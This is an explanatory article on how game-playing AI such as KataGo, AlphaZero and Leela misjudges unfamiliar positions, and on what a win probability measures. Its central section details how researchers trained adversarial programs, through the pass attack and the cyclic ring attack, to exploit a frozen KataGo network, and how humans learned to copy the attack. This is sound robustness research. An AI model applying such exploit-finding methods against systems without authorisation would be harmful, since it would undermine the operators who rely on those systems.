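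The team also played matches against AlphaZero from 74 openings, with 400 visits per move. Its strongest player was about 30 Elo points better than AlphaZero, and choosing a different specialist for each opening raised the lead to 50, equivalent to scoring 57%. The choice was based on each player's results in other games from the same opening, so the larger lead shows the value of specialists in known openings but is weaker evidence of how the team would handle a position nobody had tried.

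### Nim and the parity rule

A network could learn to judge blocked chess positions once it had practised on them. Zhou and Riis (2022, since revised) argue in *Impartial Games* that some very simple games cause a deeper problem. Their main example is Nim, which is played with several heaps of counters. On each turn a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

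To see who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. If any count is odd, the player to move can win by making all the counts even. Here is the position with heaps of 1, 3 and 4:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of 1s | 1 (odd) | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) |

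Two counts are odd, so the player to move is winning. The winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 4, which changes 100 to 010 and makes the counts 0, 2 and 2. The opponent now faces heaps of 1, 3 and 2 and must change exactly one of them. That changes at least one of its digits, so at least one count becomes odd, and the first player can make all the counts even again. An empty board has only even counts, so the player who keeps making them even will take the last counter.

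Parity is whether a count, such as the number of 1s in a string of binary digits, is even or odd. Changing any one digit reverses the parity, and knowing all but one of the digits gives no hint of what it is. In chess, by contrast, an extra rook is a good sign even if you cannot see the rest of the board. Neural networks usually learn by picking up such partial clues and refining them, but parity offers none. Experience with similar positions is also of little use in Nim, because two positions that differ by a single counter can have opposite results.

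Self-play adds a second obstacle. The program plays badly at first, so the player who should win from a position often loses. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) studies how networks learn parity from such unreliable results. Zhou and Riis cite the finding that even a modest share of wrong results can reduce a network to guessing on inputs of moderate length. The cycle of improvement that works in Go never starts if the value network only guesses.

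Zhou and Riis tested this by training an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim on boards with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. It learned to play very well on the smallest boards, but its skill did not extend to boards with ten or more heaps. On larger boards, its policy and value networks often did no better than random guessing, even though the program used search, and adjusting the training settings made little difference. The program could still play the endings correctly by searching every continuation.

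The number of possible positions helps explain where learning stopped. A board with five such heaps has 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 3,840 positions, few enough for a program to train on each one many times. With ten heaps there are about 3.7 billion. A program that has memorised results without finding the rule will start to fail at some size between five and ten heaps.

The difficulty is in learning the rule from results with a standard network. A few lines of code play Nim perfectly, and researchers have built networks that compute parity, setting the weights by hand. Zhou and Riis also mention a network called PonderNet that learned parity almost perfectly, although it could not handle inputs longer than those it had trained on. They argue that Leela's network has related trouble in some chess positions, but the search often makes up for it there.

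### Chess with a different starting set-up

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate the moves that Stockfish 16 chose in about 528 million positions. Their results show how a network handles unfamiliar positions without search. They cannot simply be applied to AlphaZero or Leela, because the transformer used no search and never played against itself.

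The team removed from the training data every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network did only slightly worse on puzzles with those features than on ordinary ones. It found Stockfish's best move 68% of the time, compared with 71%, and solved 55% of the puzzles from start to finish, compared with 59%.

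The network agreed with Stockfish's first choice in 30% of ordinary positions with extra pieces added, compared with 56% of normal test positions. Part of this drop may be harmless, because a player with three queens often has many winning moves. On the most extreme boards tested, which had up to 15 white knights, agreement fell to 2%, although 90% of the network's moves were still legal.

Full games give a clearer measure of strength. The team had the network play Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, 0 to 4. In standard chess, the network finished third of six, ahead of level 2. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, it came fifth, ahead of only level 0. It placed this low even though full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, so the network did not have to play the strangest part of the opening itself.

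Against people and programs on Lichess, the program's rating was almost the same in the two games (1,550 and 1,571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so the shuffled start weakens both sides. Stockfish searches for moves the same way from any starting position.

The network did much worse in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It finished last in a tournament against a version of Stockfish adapted to such variants, and its Lichess rating was 1,178, better than only 8% of players. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. The network had learned how the pieces move and that captures are usually good, but this was not enough to plan for a game with a different goal.

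### Which kinds of unfamiliarity do harm?

A position's apparent strangeness is a poor predictor of whether a program will misjudge it. Leela's evaluations were consistent to within 25 points on more than 99.9% of the pawnless boards with randomly placed pieces. AlphaZero failed on nearly all the blocked positions, which contain only ordinary chess pieces, despite having 2,500 times as many visits as Leela. Although the two tests measured different things, since consistent evaluations can still be wrong, the gap between the results is very large.

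A better guide to how well a program will judge a position is whether the clues that usually predict the result still work. The side with more pieces is still likely to be winning on a rotated board, but not in a Penrose position. In Go, the last move is normally a useful clue, but a meaningless stone makes it misleading. Nim has no partial clues at all. The transformer also fits this pattern. It coped with extra queens in puzzles, where the usual tactics still work, but failed at Horde, where much of what it had learned about winning no longer applied. This explanation combines evidence from quite different programs, so it is a reasonable hypothesis but not an established result.

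When a feature of the position misleads the network, search makes up for the error if it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences. A search of fifty visits removed many of KataGo's errors, and deeper searches made both Leela and Stockfish more consistent. But in a blockade or a large game of Nim, searching further mostly leads to more positions that the network misjudges for the same reason.

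How much these errors matter in practice depends on how often they come up. They were rare among random positions but common when researchers searched for them. Lan and colleagues placed the extra stones themselves and had no systematic way to lead a real game into the positions they found. The cyclic attack on KataGo uses legal moves to lead real games into positions the program misjudges.

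## Can an opponent reliably lead a superhuman Go program into a blunder?

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022, revised 2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested whether an opponent could lead KataGo into serious errors in games starting from an empty board. Their attacking program, which a Go novice could beat, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that they estimate to be far stronger than any human.

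### Training a program to beat one opponent

The team called the attacking program the adversary and KataGo the victim. They froze the victim's network, so it could not learn from its losses. The same is true of any program that people download and run. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it could also submit any position to KataGo's network and get back the priors and value. It had no access to the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has at least this much access.

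The adversary trained by playing against KataGo instead of copies of itself. It learned only from positions where it was the one to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, needing about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

Wang and colleagues also changed the tree search. A normal search uses the program's own network for both players and looks for the opponent's best replies. The adversary's search sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network, choosing each move with the probability that network gave it. For example, suppose a trap wins unless KataGo plays the one correct defence, and KataGo's policy network gives that defence a probability of 3%. A normal search that finds the defence will rate the trap as losing. The adversary's search includes the defence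 in only about 3% of its simulations, so it gives the trap about a 97% chance of success.

This method models KataGo as playing without search, so it underestimates a victim that searches. The team also tried a more accurate version that ran a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's simulated turns. If the adversary uses 600 visits and the victim 4,096, this can take about 2.5 million evaluations per move. The team used the faster method for most experiments, and it was good enough to win.

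A randomly initialized network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and have few successes to learn from. The team therefore started the main adversary against an early, small KataGo network without search. Each time the adversary was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger network. After 11 networks it had reached the strongest one, and the team then raised that network's search in steps up to 131,072 visits per move. For most of these steps, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

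Training the adversary took about 2,200 processor-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played about a million games, under 2% of KataGo's total, but the later games took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so much. A version of the adversary from about halfway through training won 94% of its games against KataGo set to 4,096 visits.

### The pass attack

The team's first adversary trained for a much shorter time, using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and faced only versions of KataGo that played without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest network. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, placed a few stones inside KataGo's area and passed. KataGo then passed too, which ended the game, and the adversary won when the score was counted.

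Human players would have agreed that the adversary's scattered stones were dead, removed them and given KataGo nearly the whole board. But these games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score a board without judging which stones are dead. The computer removes only stones that could not survive even if the other side passed on every turn. An empty area counts for a player only if it borders no stones of the other colour. The empty points in KataGo's large area counted for nobody because the area also bordered the adversary's scattered stones, while the adversary's corner counted in full. KataGo could have won by playing on and capturing those stones.

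Many Go players objected that this exploited a technicality, including Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the 2023 version of the study. In a Reddit thread started by xutw21, he said he suspected that the attack took advantage of how the scoring rules were documented and implemented more than of the model. His reason was partly that a person could copy the attack so easily.

The team replied that KataGo had lost under rules it had trained on. Its network receives the scoring rules as an input, and this version of Tromp-Taylor was the most common one in its training games. The team had turned off optional settings that make KataGo pass earlier, as people do. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) adds that KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how people play, so it was largely luck that the attack did not work under human rules.

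These replies show that KataGo made a real mistake, but one much less serious than losing under the rules people use. A little search also prevents it. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move, and it could not beat KataGo at 32 or more visits. Even a simple program that played random moves as close to the edge as possible won 45% of its games as White against KataGo's network without search.

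The team stopped the pass attack with a patch that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own completely secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patch caused a new problem in seki, where two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave the position alone. In one example, KataGo was 8.5 points ahead and could have won by passing, but the patch forced it to play in the seki and it lost by 25.5 points. Another adversary learned to set up these positions.

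### The cyclic attack in one game

Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. It learned to win by letting KataGo surround a small group with a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing it.

The ring looks strong but may have no eyes. If the small group inside it is alive, KataGo cannot turn the space inside the ring into eyes. Once the opponent has surrounded the ring from outside, KataGo can save it only by breaking out, capturing some of the surrounding stones or finding room for two eyes. If KataGo does none of these in time, the opponent captures the ring.

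The team's Go expert analysed a typical game in which the adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo had a large advantage before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small, square group that did not have two eyes, and a strong player would normally have called it dead. Elsewhere the adversary played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

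From move 74, the adversary used the apparently dead stones to start an encirclement. KataGo's stones in the top left formed a ring, and the adversary closed in around them over more than 100 moves. The expert suspected that KataGo's strength in the centre made this easier, because a program that is far ahead in an area can usually safely ignore several moves there.

KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin until the adversary played move 189. The expert thought that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move, but KataGo played elsewhere. The game continued for 109 moves after move 189, and KataGo could not make up for losing the ring.

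The inner group appeared to be dead in this game, but it does not have to be. The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* recommends that human players start with a small group that has just enough room to live.

### How often the cyclic attack wins

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below. It had trained only against KataGo, so the matches against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo tested whether the same attack would work on other programs.

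| Opponent | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Leela Zero | 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

This adversary's results were similar with and without the patch, so it did not depend on the restriction on passing. The team estimates that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search and surpasses the best humans at about 128 visits per move. The attack still won most games against KataGo with ten million visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports new cyclic attacks that beat KataGo networks retrained to resist such attacks.

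The games were rarely close, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap. Gleave's research organisation, FAR AI, has published ten sample games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. According to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won eight of them, seven by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture.

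The adversary took a long time to learn this attack. Around 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search, by surrounding large groups that were short of liberties, but it won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. By about 270 million steps it was mostly attacking rings. It still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, probably because KataGo's search could detect the capture in advance. To succeed against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the trap seems to need at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the ring's capture.

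An early, weak KataGo network resisted some of these attacks better than the strongest one did. The expert thought the early network also failed to detect the danger, but that it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. Human beginners often make such moves.

In each of ten games that it lost, the adversary created a ring or something very close to one. In four, it could have captured the ring but let it escape, sometimes because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. Many of KataGo's moves there would also have been natural ways to finish a game it was winning, so they do not prove that it had seen the threat.

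### The adversary's own losses

An adversary that beats KataGo might simply be a better Go player, so the team also tested its adversaries against people. Wang, who describes himself as a weak amateur, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. He also beat the pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points, according to FAR AI's *Human games*.

The team then ran the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a novice rank of about 17 kyu. Its search still modelled its human opponents as KataGo, which may have hurt its play. The team doubts that a better model would have helped much, since the adversary had trouble even with some other versions of KataGo.

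The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. Game theorists call such a relation non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's losses are a large exception to a pattern that Czarnecki and colleagues described in 2020. They argued that real games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger, which would make such a loop unlikely among the strongest players.

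### Other programs and human attackers

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo lost far fewer games than KataGo, but even a few losses to a novice-level player are surprising. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wang calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world number one would be rated among the world's top 250. The adversary beat both programs with the same kind of ring, even though its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs.

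David Wu, KataGo's author, replied in the same discussion that an adversary trained directly against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably win consistently. He had tested those two programs and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three badly misjudged them. An independent attack from about the same time suggests that the problem is wider than KataGo. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and it won 65% of games when AlphaZero used 800 visits. It is unclear whether AlphaZero was superhuman at that setting. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength in several ways, and the estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human.

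People can use the cyclic attack too. Pelrine learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available there at the time.

In a talk on *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang showed one of Pelrine's wins against KataGo. About a hundred moves in, KataGo had surrounded Pelrine's small group in the top right and was roughly 50 points ahead. Pelrine began to surround KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo had many chances to stop him but took none, and resigned when the ring could no longer escape.

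Pelrine also won when he gave JBXKata005 three, five and nine handicap stones. A human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. In the nine-stone game, KataGo's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, and his outer encirclement had many gaps. KataGo could easily have made life or captured important stones, but it did neither, lost the ring and resigned.

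The method still takes skill. By the essay's estimate, Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur, roughly comparable to an International Master in chess. The attacker has to keep the outer ring closed, answer the program's real threats and hold enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. An ordinary count of the liberties may suggest that the attacker will lose the race, but the essay advises going ahead anyway, since the program will often play elsewhere instead of defending. Gleave and colleagues report that other players have since used the attack to beat strong programs including Sai and Fine Art.

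### Why a ring might confuse the network

Wu's explanation starts from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from a point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore travels only one point per layer and needs many layers to cross a large group. In his comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone, with each stone adding the liberties next to it.

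This works well for a line of stones, because the totals from its two ends come from different parts of the group. It also works for a group with branches. In a ring, however, a total can go all the way around and count the same liberties again. In a ring of 20 stones with ten liberties, the total would be correct at ten after 20 steps, but it would be 20 after 40 steps. The network would then treat a group in serious danger as if it had plenty of time.

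To avoid this, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Wu thinks this is harder to learn and that ordinary training rarely requires it. He estimates that fewer than one game in 1,000 contains a large ring that is not already safe for some other reason. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation but allowed that the details could be wrong.

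The essay's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring. When he edited the positions so that KataGo's stones still surrounded the inner group but no longer connected in a loop, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring.

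Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with two artificial boards. They swapped the colours of two stones to complete or break a ring, without changing the score, any group's liberties or the best next moves. Many KataGo networks gave the two boards very different evaluations. This is strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error, but it does not show that the networks count liberties twice.

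The team also looked for the error inside the network and found a few channels in layer 26, out of about 40, that responded very differently to a complete ring and to a broken one. A channel is one set of values that a layer computes for the whole board. The difference disappeared when they compared two boards on which the ring was already broken. A network that had trained on ring positions differed from the original mainly in the same channels. The team warns that the error may begin in earlier layers, and they did not work out what these channels compute. KataGo also receives some hand-coded information about liberties, which evidently does not prevent the mistake.

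There is better evidence that rings are too rare in training. From December 2022, Wu had about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions with rings, and two months later he reported that many of its priors and values for such positions had changed dramatically. KataGo could learn to judge many of them better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its network cannot represent the right answer.

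It is less clear how much of the problem comes from convolutions and how much from self-play. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all use both, so the mistake they share could come from either or both. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reports that an adversary also won 78% of games against a Go program built on a vision transformer, a network that does not rely on convolutions. So replacing convolutions is not enough to make a program safe, though the transformer may have failed for a different reason.

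### Is KataGo still superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program does not deserve to be called superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it repeatedly. The essay originally described Go as "unsolved", but its author changed the title after readers objected that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known.

Some readers replied that a computer, rather than people, had found the weakness, after a training run that used a substantial fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. The essay's author compared this to a player beating Magnus Carlsen with a move that a computer had found against one of his favourite openings, and argued that the player would still have won the game. A critic answered that someone who could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times would have a much weaker claim to the victory.

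The author replied that Pelrine could not memorise millions of games, so he had to learn a general strategy and apply it in new positions, as people do when they learn from a human teacher. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness so simple that a generally weak player could use it to beat him.

This is a good answer to the claim that only the computer deserves credit for the wins, but it does not settle what "superhuman" should measure. People who still use the word for KataGo can point to its average results. In normal games it beats even the best players, and the team estimates that KataGo with 512 visits is rated about 4,500, more than 600 points above the top human. A gap that size means winning about 97% of games. A rare weakness that nobody is trying to exploit would hardly affect this average.

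However, the rating is less certain than it looks, because the team estimated it without matches between this version of KataGo and top professionals. They started from ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins against four professionals and used games between programs to estimate how much stronger KataGo was. This method assumes that strength is transitive, and the adversary shows that the assumption can fail badly. The estimate is still reasonable for opponents who play normal Go, but it is of little use for predicting KataGo's results against someone who knows the cyclic attack.

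A human champion could also adapt after losing to the same trick a few times, while the frozen KataGo could not. The comparison with Carlsen is therefore less fair to KataGo if "superhuman" refers to the best a training method can produce. If it refers to the program people download and play, the inability to adapt is part of the program's weakness.

Gleave and Wu both now qualify the word "superhuman". Scientific American quotes Gleave as saying that his team now uses the phrase "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Wu's wording fits the evidence best, because it makes the claim that the ratings support without implying that no human can beat these programs.

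## What does a program's win probability mean, and when does it mislead?

In most of its losses to the cyclic adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% almost until the capture. We need to know what that percentage measures to judge whether it was wrong, and in what sense.

### What the number predicts

KataGo's value network learns from the results of self-play games, so an 80% win probability for Black means that Black would win about 80 out of 100 games if KataGo played both sides from that position.

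The training method pushes the network towards that share. Suppose that self-play produces many positions that the network cannot tell apart, and that the player to move wins a share p of them. If the network gives all of them the probability q, its average squared error, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The average squared error is smallest when q equals p. AlphaGo Zero used a squared error of this kind. KataGo uses a logarithmic penalty, −log of the probability given to the actual result, and the average of this penalty is also smallest when q equals p.

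With perfect play, every Go position is a certain win for one side, so a win probability of 80% reflects the program's uncertainty about which side that is. The figure should hold across many positions rated at 80%, but not necessarily for any one of them. If the program played a single position against itself 10,000 times, the favored side might win 9,900 games or almost none, for example if the result depends on one large group and the program keeps finding the same way to save or kill it.

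The win probability also doesn't account for who is playing. *Strength Estimation in the Game of Go* (Neubauer, 2024) defines the win rate as the result between equally matched opponents who can still make mistakes, which separates the position from the players' skill. KataGo may show 99% for a lead that depends on finding 20 exact moves, but a person's chance of winning from there may be much lower. This is one reason even a professional such as Shin Jin-seo can lose from a displayed 99%. Neubauer adds that human players make such large mistakes that one side is soon almost certain to win, and further bad moves then barely change the win rate. For reviewing human games, he prefers to measure the lead in points as well.

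Anyone with enough game records can convert a program's evaluations into chances for a particular group of players. The University at Buffalo's *Value and Points Expectation* (2025), a set of course notes, does this in chess. It takes over 100,000 positions from games between players rated within 10 points of 2000, sorts them by a chess engine's evaluation v and divides them into blocks of 100. The average score in each block, with a draw counted as half a win, follows an S-shaped curve:

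expected score = A + (K − A) / (1 + e^(−Bv))

A and K are the lowest and highest scores on the curve, and B sets how steeply it rises. The curve describes players rated about 2000. Grandmasters convert the same advantage more often, so their results follow a different curve.

The cyclic adversary plays differently from both a copy of KataGo and a typical human player. KataGo's 99% could have been a good prediction of self-play even in a position it went on to lose, because a copy of KataGo in the adversary's place would probably not have attacked the ring. AlphaGo's 70% estimate of its chances against Lee Sedol has the same limitation.

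### Measuring calibration

Estimates are calibrated when they match the results. For example, a program should win about 60% of the positions it rates at 60%. The most direct test is to collect 1,000 positions with that rating, have the program play each one out against itself, and count the wins. In *On the accuracy of winrates* (2018), a forum user called moha suggested using the results of existing self-play games instead. This was not possible for Leela Zero, because its training records apparently kept the visit counts but not the estimates.

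The positions should come from different games, because neighbouring positions in one game share a result. Even a calibrated program's win count will vary by chance, usually between 570 and 630 in 1,000 positions rated 60%. Very high estimates are the hardest to check. A calibrated program should lose about ten of 1,000 positions rated 99%, but by chance it could easily lose 15, the number expected at 98.5%. Telling the two rates apart takes many thousands of positions.

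Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. A program that estimated 50% in every position would be perfectly calibrated if each side won half the games. Researchers therefore often report the logarithmic penalty as well. With natural logarithms, the penalty for an estimate of 99% is 0.01 if the program wins and 4.6 if it loses, while the penalty for 50% is 0.69 either way.

Calibration is also an average over a particular set of positions, so a program can be well calibrated on the whole set and still fail completely on a few of them. Suppose a program rates 100,000 positions at 99%, but 100 of them contain a ring and it always loses those. If it wins 99.1% of the others, it wins 99.0% overall, which matches its rating. An opponent who can steer every game into one of those 100 positions will still win every time.

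Very little has been published on how well calibrated the leading programs are in ordinary play. In the 2018 discussion, moha guessed that the estimates were reasonably accurate near 50% and 100% and at least in the right order between them. Spight, in *On the accuracy of winrates*, considered the question open. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* comes close to answering it for KataGo by plotting the program's average penalty over the course of its self-play games. Wang and colleagues needed this only as a baseline for the attack. An average penalty does not show whether KataGo wins 99% of the positions it rates at 99%.

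According to a Lichess forum post, *wdl and centipawn transition everywhere notes*, the chess projects Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero have both fitted curves linking evaluations to rates of wins, draws and losses. Such a curve should be well calibrated for the kind of games used to fit it, but may not be for other games. The consistency checks by Fluri and colleagues do not show whether it is, because they do not compare evaluations with results.

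### How often should a 99% favourite lose?

If a program's estimates use all the information in the position correctly, nobody should be able to predict from that information whether they will rise or fall on average. If the estimate is 60% now but is expected to average 65% after the next move, it should already be 65%.

The estimate may still rise more often than it falls. An estimate of 60% could rise to 70% two times in three and fall to 40% one time in three, because the average of those results is 60%. A player who is far ahead will usually see many small rises, balanced by an occasional large drop.

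The same reasoning limits how often a program can look certain to win and then lose. Suppose that it starts each game at 50% and that its estimate reaches 99% at some point in a share r of the games. If the estimates are calibrated at that moment, the program wins 99% of those games. It wins only half of all games, so

0.99 · r ≤ 0.5, or r ≤ 0.5 / 0.99 ≈ 0.505

It loses 1% of the games that reach 99%, so the share that reach 99% and still end in a loss is at most

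(0.5 / 0.99) × 0.01 ≈ 0.005

This is about 0.5%, or one game in 200. The limits for other estimates follow in the same way:

| Estimate reached | Largest share of games that reach it and are then lost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6%, or 1 in 18 |
| 95% | 2.6%, or 1 in 38 |
| 99% | 0.5%, or 1 in 198 |
| 99.9% | 0.05%, or 1 in 1,998 |

These limits apply to one player. Either player can throw away a winning position, so a 99% favourite could lose in up to about one game in 100. A few famous collapses in thousands of professional games are therefore not evidence that the estimates are wrong.

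### KataGo's estimates during the cyclic attack

KataGo far exceeded this limit against the cyclic adversary. The patched version, using 4,096 visits per move, lost 1,007 of 1,052 games. If its estimates had been calibrated for this opponent, it would have lost at most about five games after reaching 99%. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game. Even if only half of the lost games had reached 99%, that would be about 500, nearly a hundred times the limit.

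In the game that the team's Go expert analysed in detail, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. That was fair, because the adversary had opened poorly. The estimates became misleading later, as the adversary closed in on the ring.

KataGo's estimated win probability often collapsed just one move before the capture. In 25 games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits per move, its last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 losses with ten million visits per move, the average was 8.4 moves. Someone relying on the win probability would often have seen no sign of trouble until several moves after the game was lost.

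The team also plotted KataGo's average logarithmic penalty during the games it lost with 4,096 visits. The penalty stayed well above the self-play baseline for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists eight losses at this setting, which lasted between 347 and 500 moves. In a 350-move game, the estimates would therefore become reliable only after about move 300. The games continue long after the ring is captured because the patch prevents KataGo from passing early.

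In some games the estimate swung back and forth before it settled. Wang and colleagues show one picked at random, in which KataGo's estimate jumped repeatedly between moves 248 and 272. The players were fighting a ko, a position in which they can take turns capturing a single stone. The rules forbid recapturing immediately, so a player first makes a threat elsewhere. These exchanges may have moved the capture in and out of reach of KataGo's search, a problem known as the horizon effect.

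Repeated swings of this size suggest by themselves that the estimate is poorly calibrated. If a game starts at 50% and you add up the squares of every change in a well-calibrated estimate, the total averages 0.25. The changes have no predictable direction, so on average their squares add up to the square of the overall change, which is from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. A single drop from 99% to 1% contributes 0.96. Three such swings add up to about 2.9, and a well-calibrated estimate would reach a total that high in fewer than one game in ten.

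The adversary's estimates in the same games changed much more slowly and were less confident. Its value network had trained on games against KataGo, which included many captured rings, so it predicted the result against this particular opponent.

KataGo estimates the score accurately once the ring is off the board. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* shows three losses by a later KataGo network that had trained on some ring positions. At the end of these games, the network's win probability was 0.00, and its predicted losing margins were 103.1, 84.5 and 54.5 points, compared with listed margins of 104.5, 84.5 and 54.5.

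### Why the estimate falls so late

The main cause is that the value network misevaluates the ring. The tree search can then delay the correction further, because the displayed win probability is an average over many visits.

Suppose KataGo keeps 1,000 visits from its previous search, with an average win probability of 99%. It then finds a capture, and every new visit returns 1%. The average is still 90% after 100 new visits, 79% after 250, and 50% after 1,000.

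A real search would switch to other moves after finding that one was losing, and this can keep the average high for longer. According to KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!* release notes, the program gives more weight to new moves when those it has already tried turn out worse than expected. This normally makes sense, but if the value network misjudges the ring, the new moves start with the same false 99%.

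As an example with invented numbers, suppose KataGo has 20 reasonable moves elsewhere on the board, none of which saves the ring, and each takes 200 visits to refute. The search then needs 4,000 of its 4,096 visits to discover that they all lose. A few moves later the capture is closer, and ten visits may be enough for each move. The search now finds the problem after 200 visits, and an estimate that stayed near 99% for most of the game can collapse in a single turn.

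Averaging can also make a position look worse than it is. A computer can speed up the search by running many visits at once in separate threads. In earlier versions of KataGo, according to the release notes, some threads had to search poor moves because others had already taken the good ones. The low values from these moves distorted the averages enough to make KataGo miss tactics or play very strange moves. The developers say they have mostly solved this.

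### Can KataGo predict its own errors?

Some Go players wanted programs to show a margin of error next to the win probability. Spight said he would hardly consider Black ahead at 55% if the average error was 10%. But moha argued that it makes little sense to ask the same source for both the estimate and its margin of error. If a program had information showing that its 55% was unreliable, it could use that information to move the estimate closer to 50%, so the win probability should already reflect any such information.

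This is a good argument about the final result, but a program can still predict how much its own estimate will change in the next few moves. KataGo might rate two positions at 60%. In the first, nothing urgent is happening, and the estimate will probably stay within two points of 60%. In the second, the next few moves will decide a capturing race and move the estimate to either 95% or 5%. For these to average 60%, the estimate must go to 95% about 61% of the time. The typical change, measured as the square root of the average squared change, is then about 44 points.

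KataGo's network has an extra output, trained to predict how much its evaluation of a position will differ from the search results over the next few turns of self-play. The release notes list two such values, one for the win probability and one for the score, and describe them as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty.

The search gives less weight to evaluations with a large predicted error, roughly in inverse proportion to it. Suppose one visit returns 90% from a quiet position with a predicted error of 2 points, and another returns 30% from an unsettled fight with a predicted error of 20. The plain average is 60%, but if the first evaluation counts ten times as much, the average is about 85%. The search still explores the fight. In the 2018 thread, moha had described a scheme like this, in which uncertain visits add little weight, so the search keeps treating the move as underexplored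 and sends more visits there. These should eventually reach positions where the fight is over.

Weighting evaluations by their predicted error works well when the network has learned which positions are unsettled, as it will have for common capturing races. But if neither copy of KataGo detects the danger of a large ring in self-play, the evaluation stays near 99% for the next few turns, and the network learns to predict a small error. The search then gives the false 99% a high weight. The predicted error therefore probably fails for the same reason as the value network, and it could even make the search rely more on the wrong evaluation.

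The predicted error might work better just before the capture, when the search is close to finding the loss. Self-play games that end with a captured ring would train the network to predict large changes there, but such games were rare before KataGo's author added ring positions to the training. After that, the predicted error might rise in these positions even before the value network evaluated them accurately.

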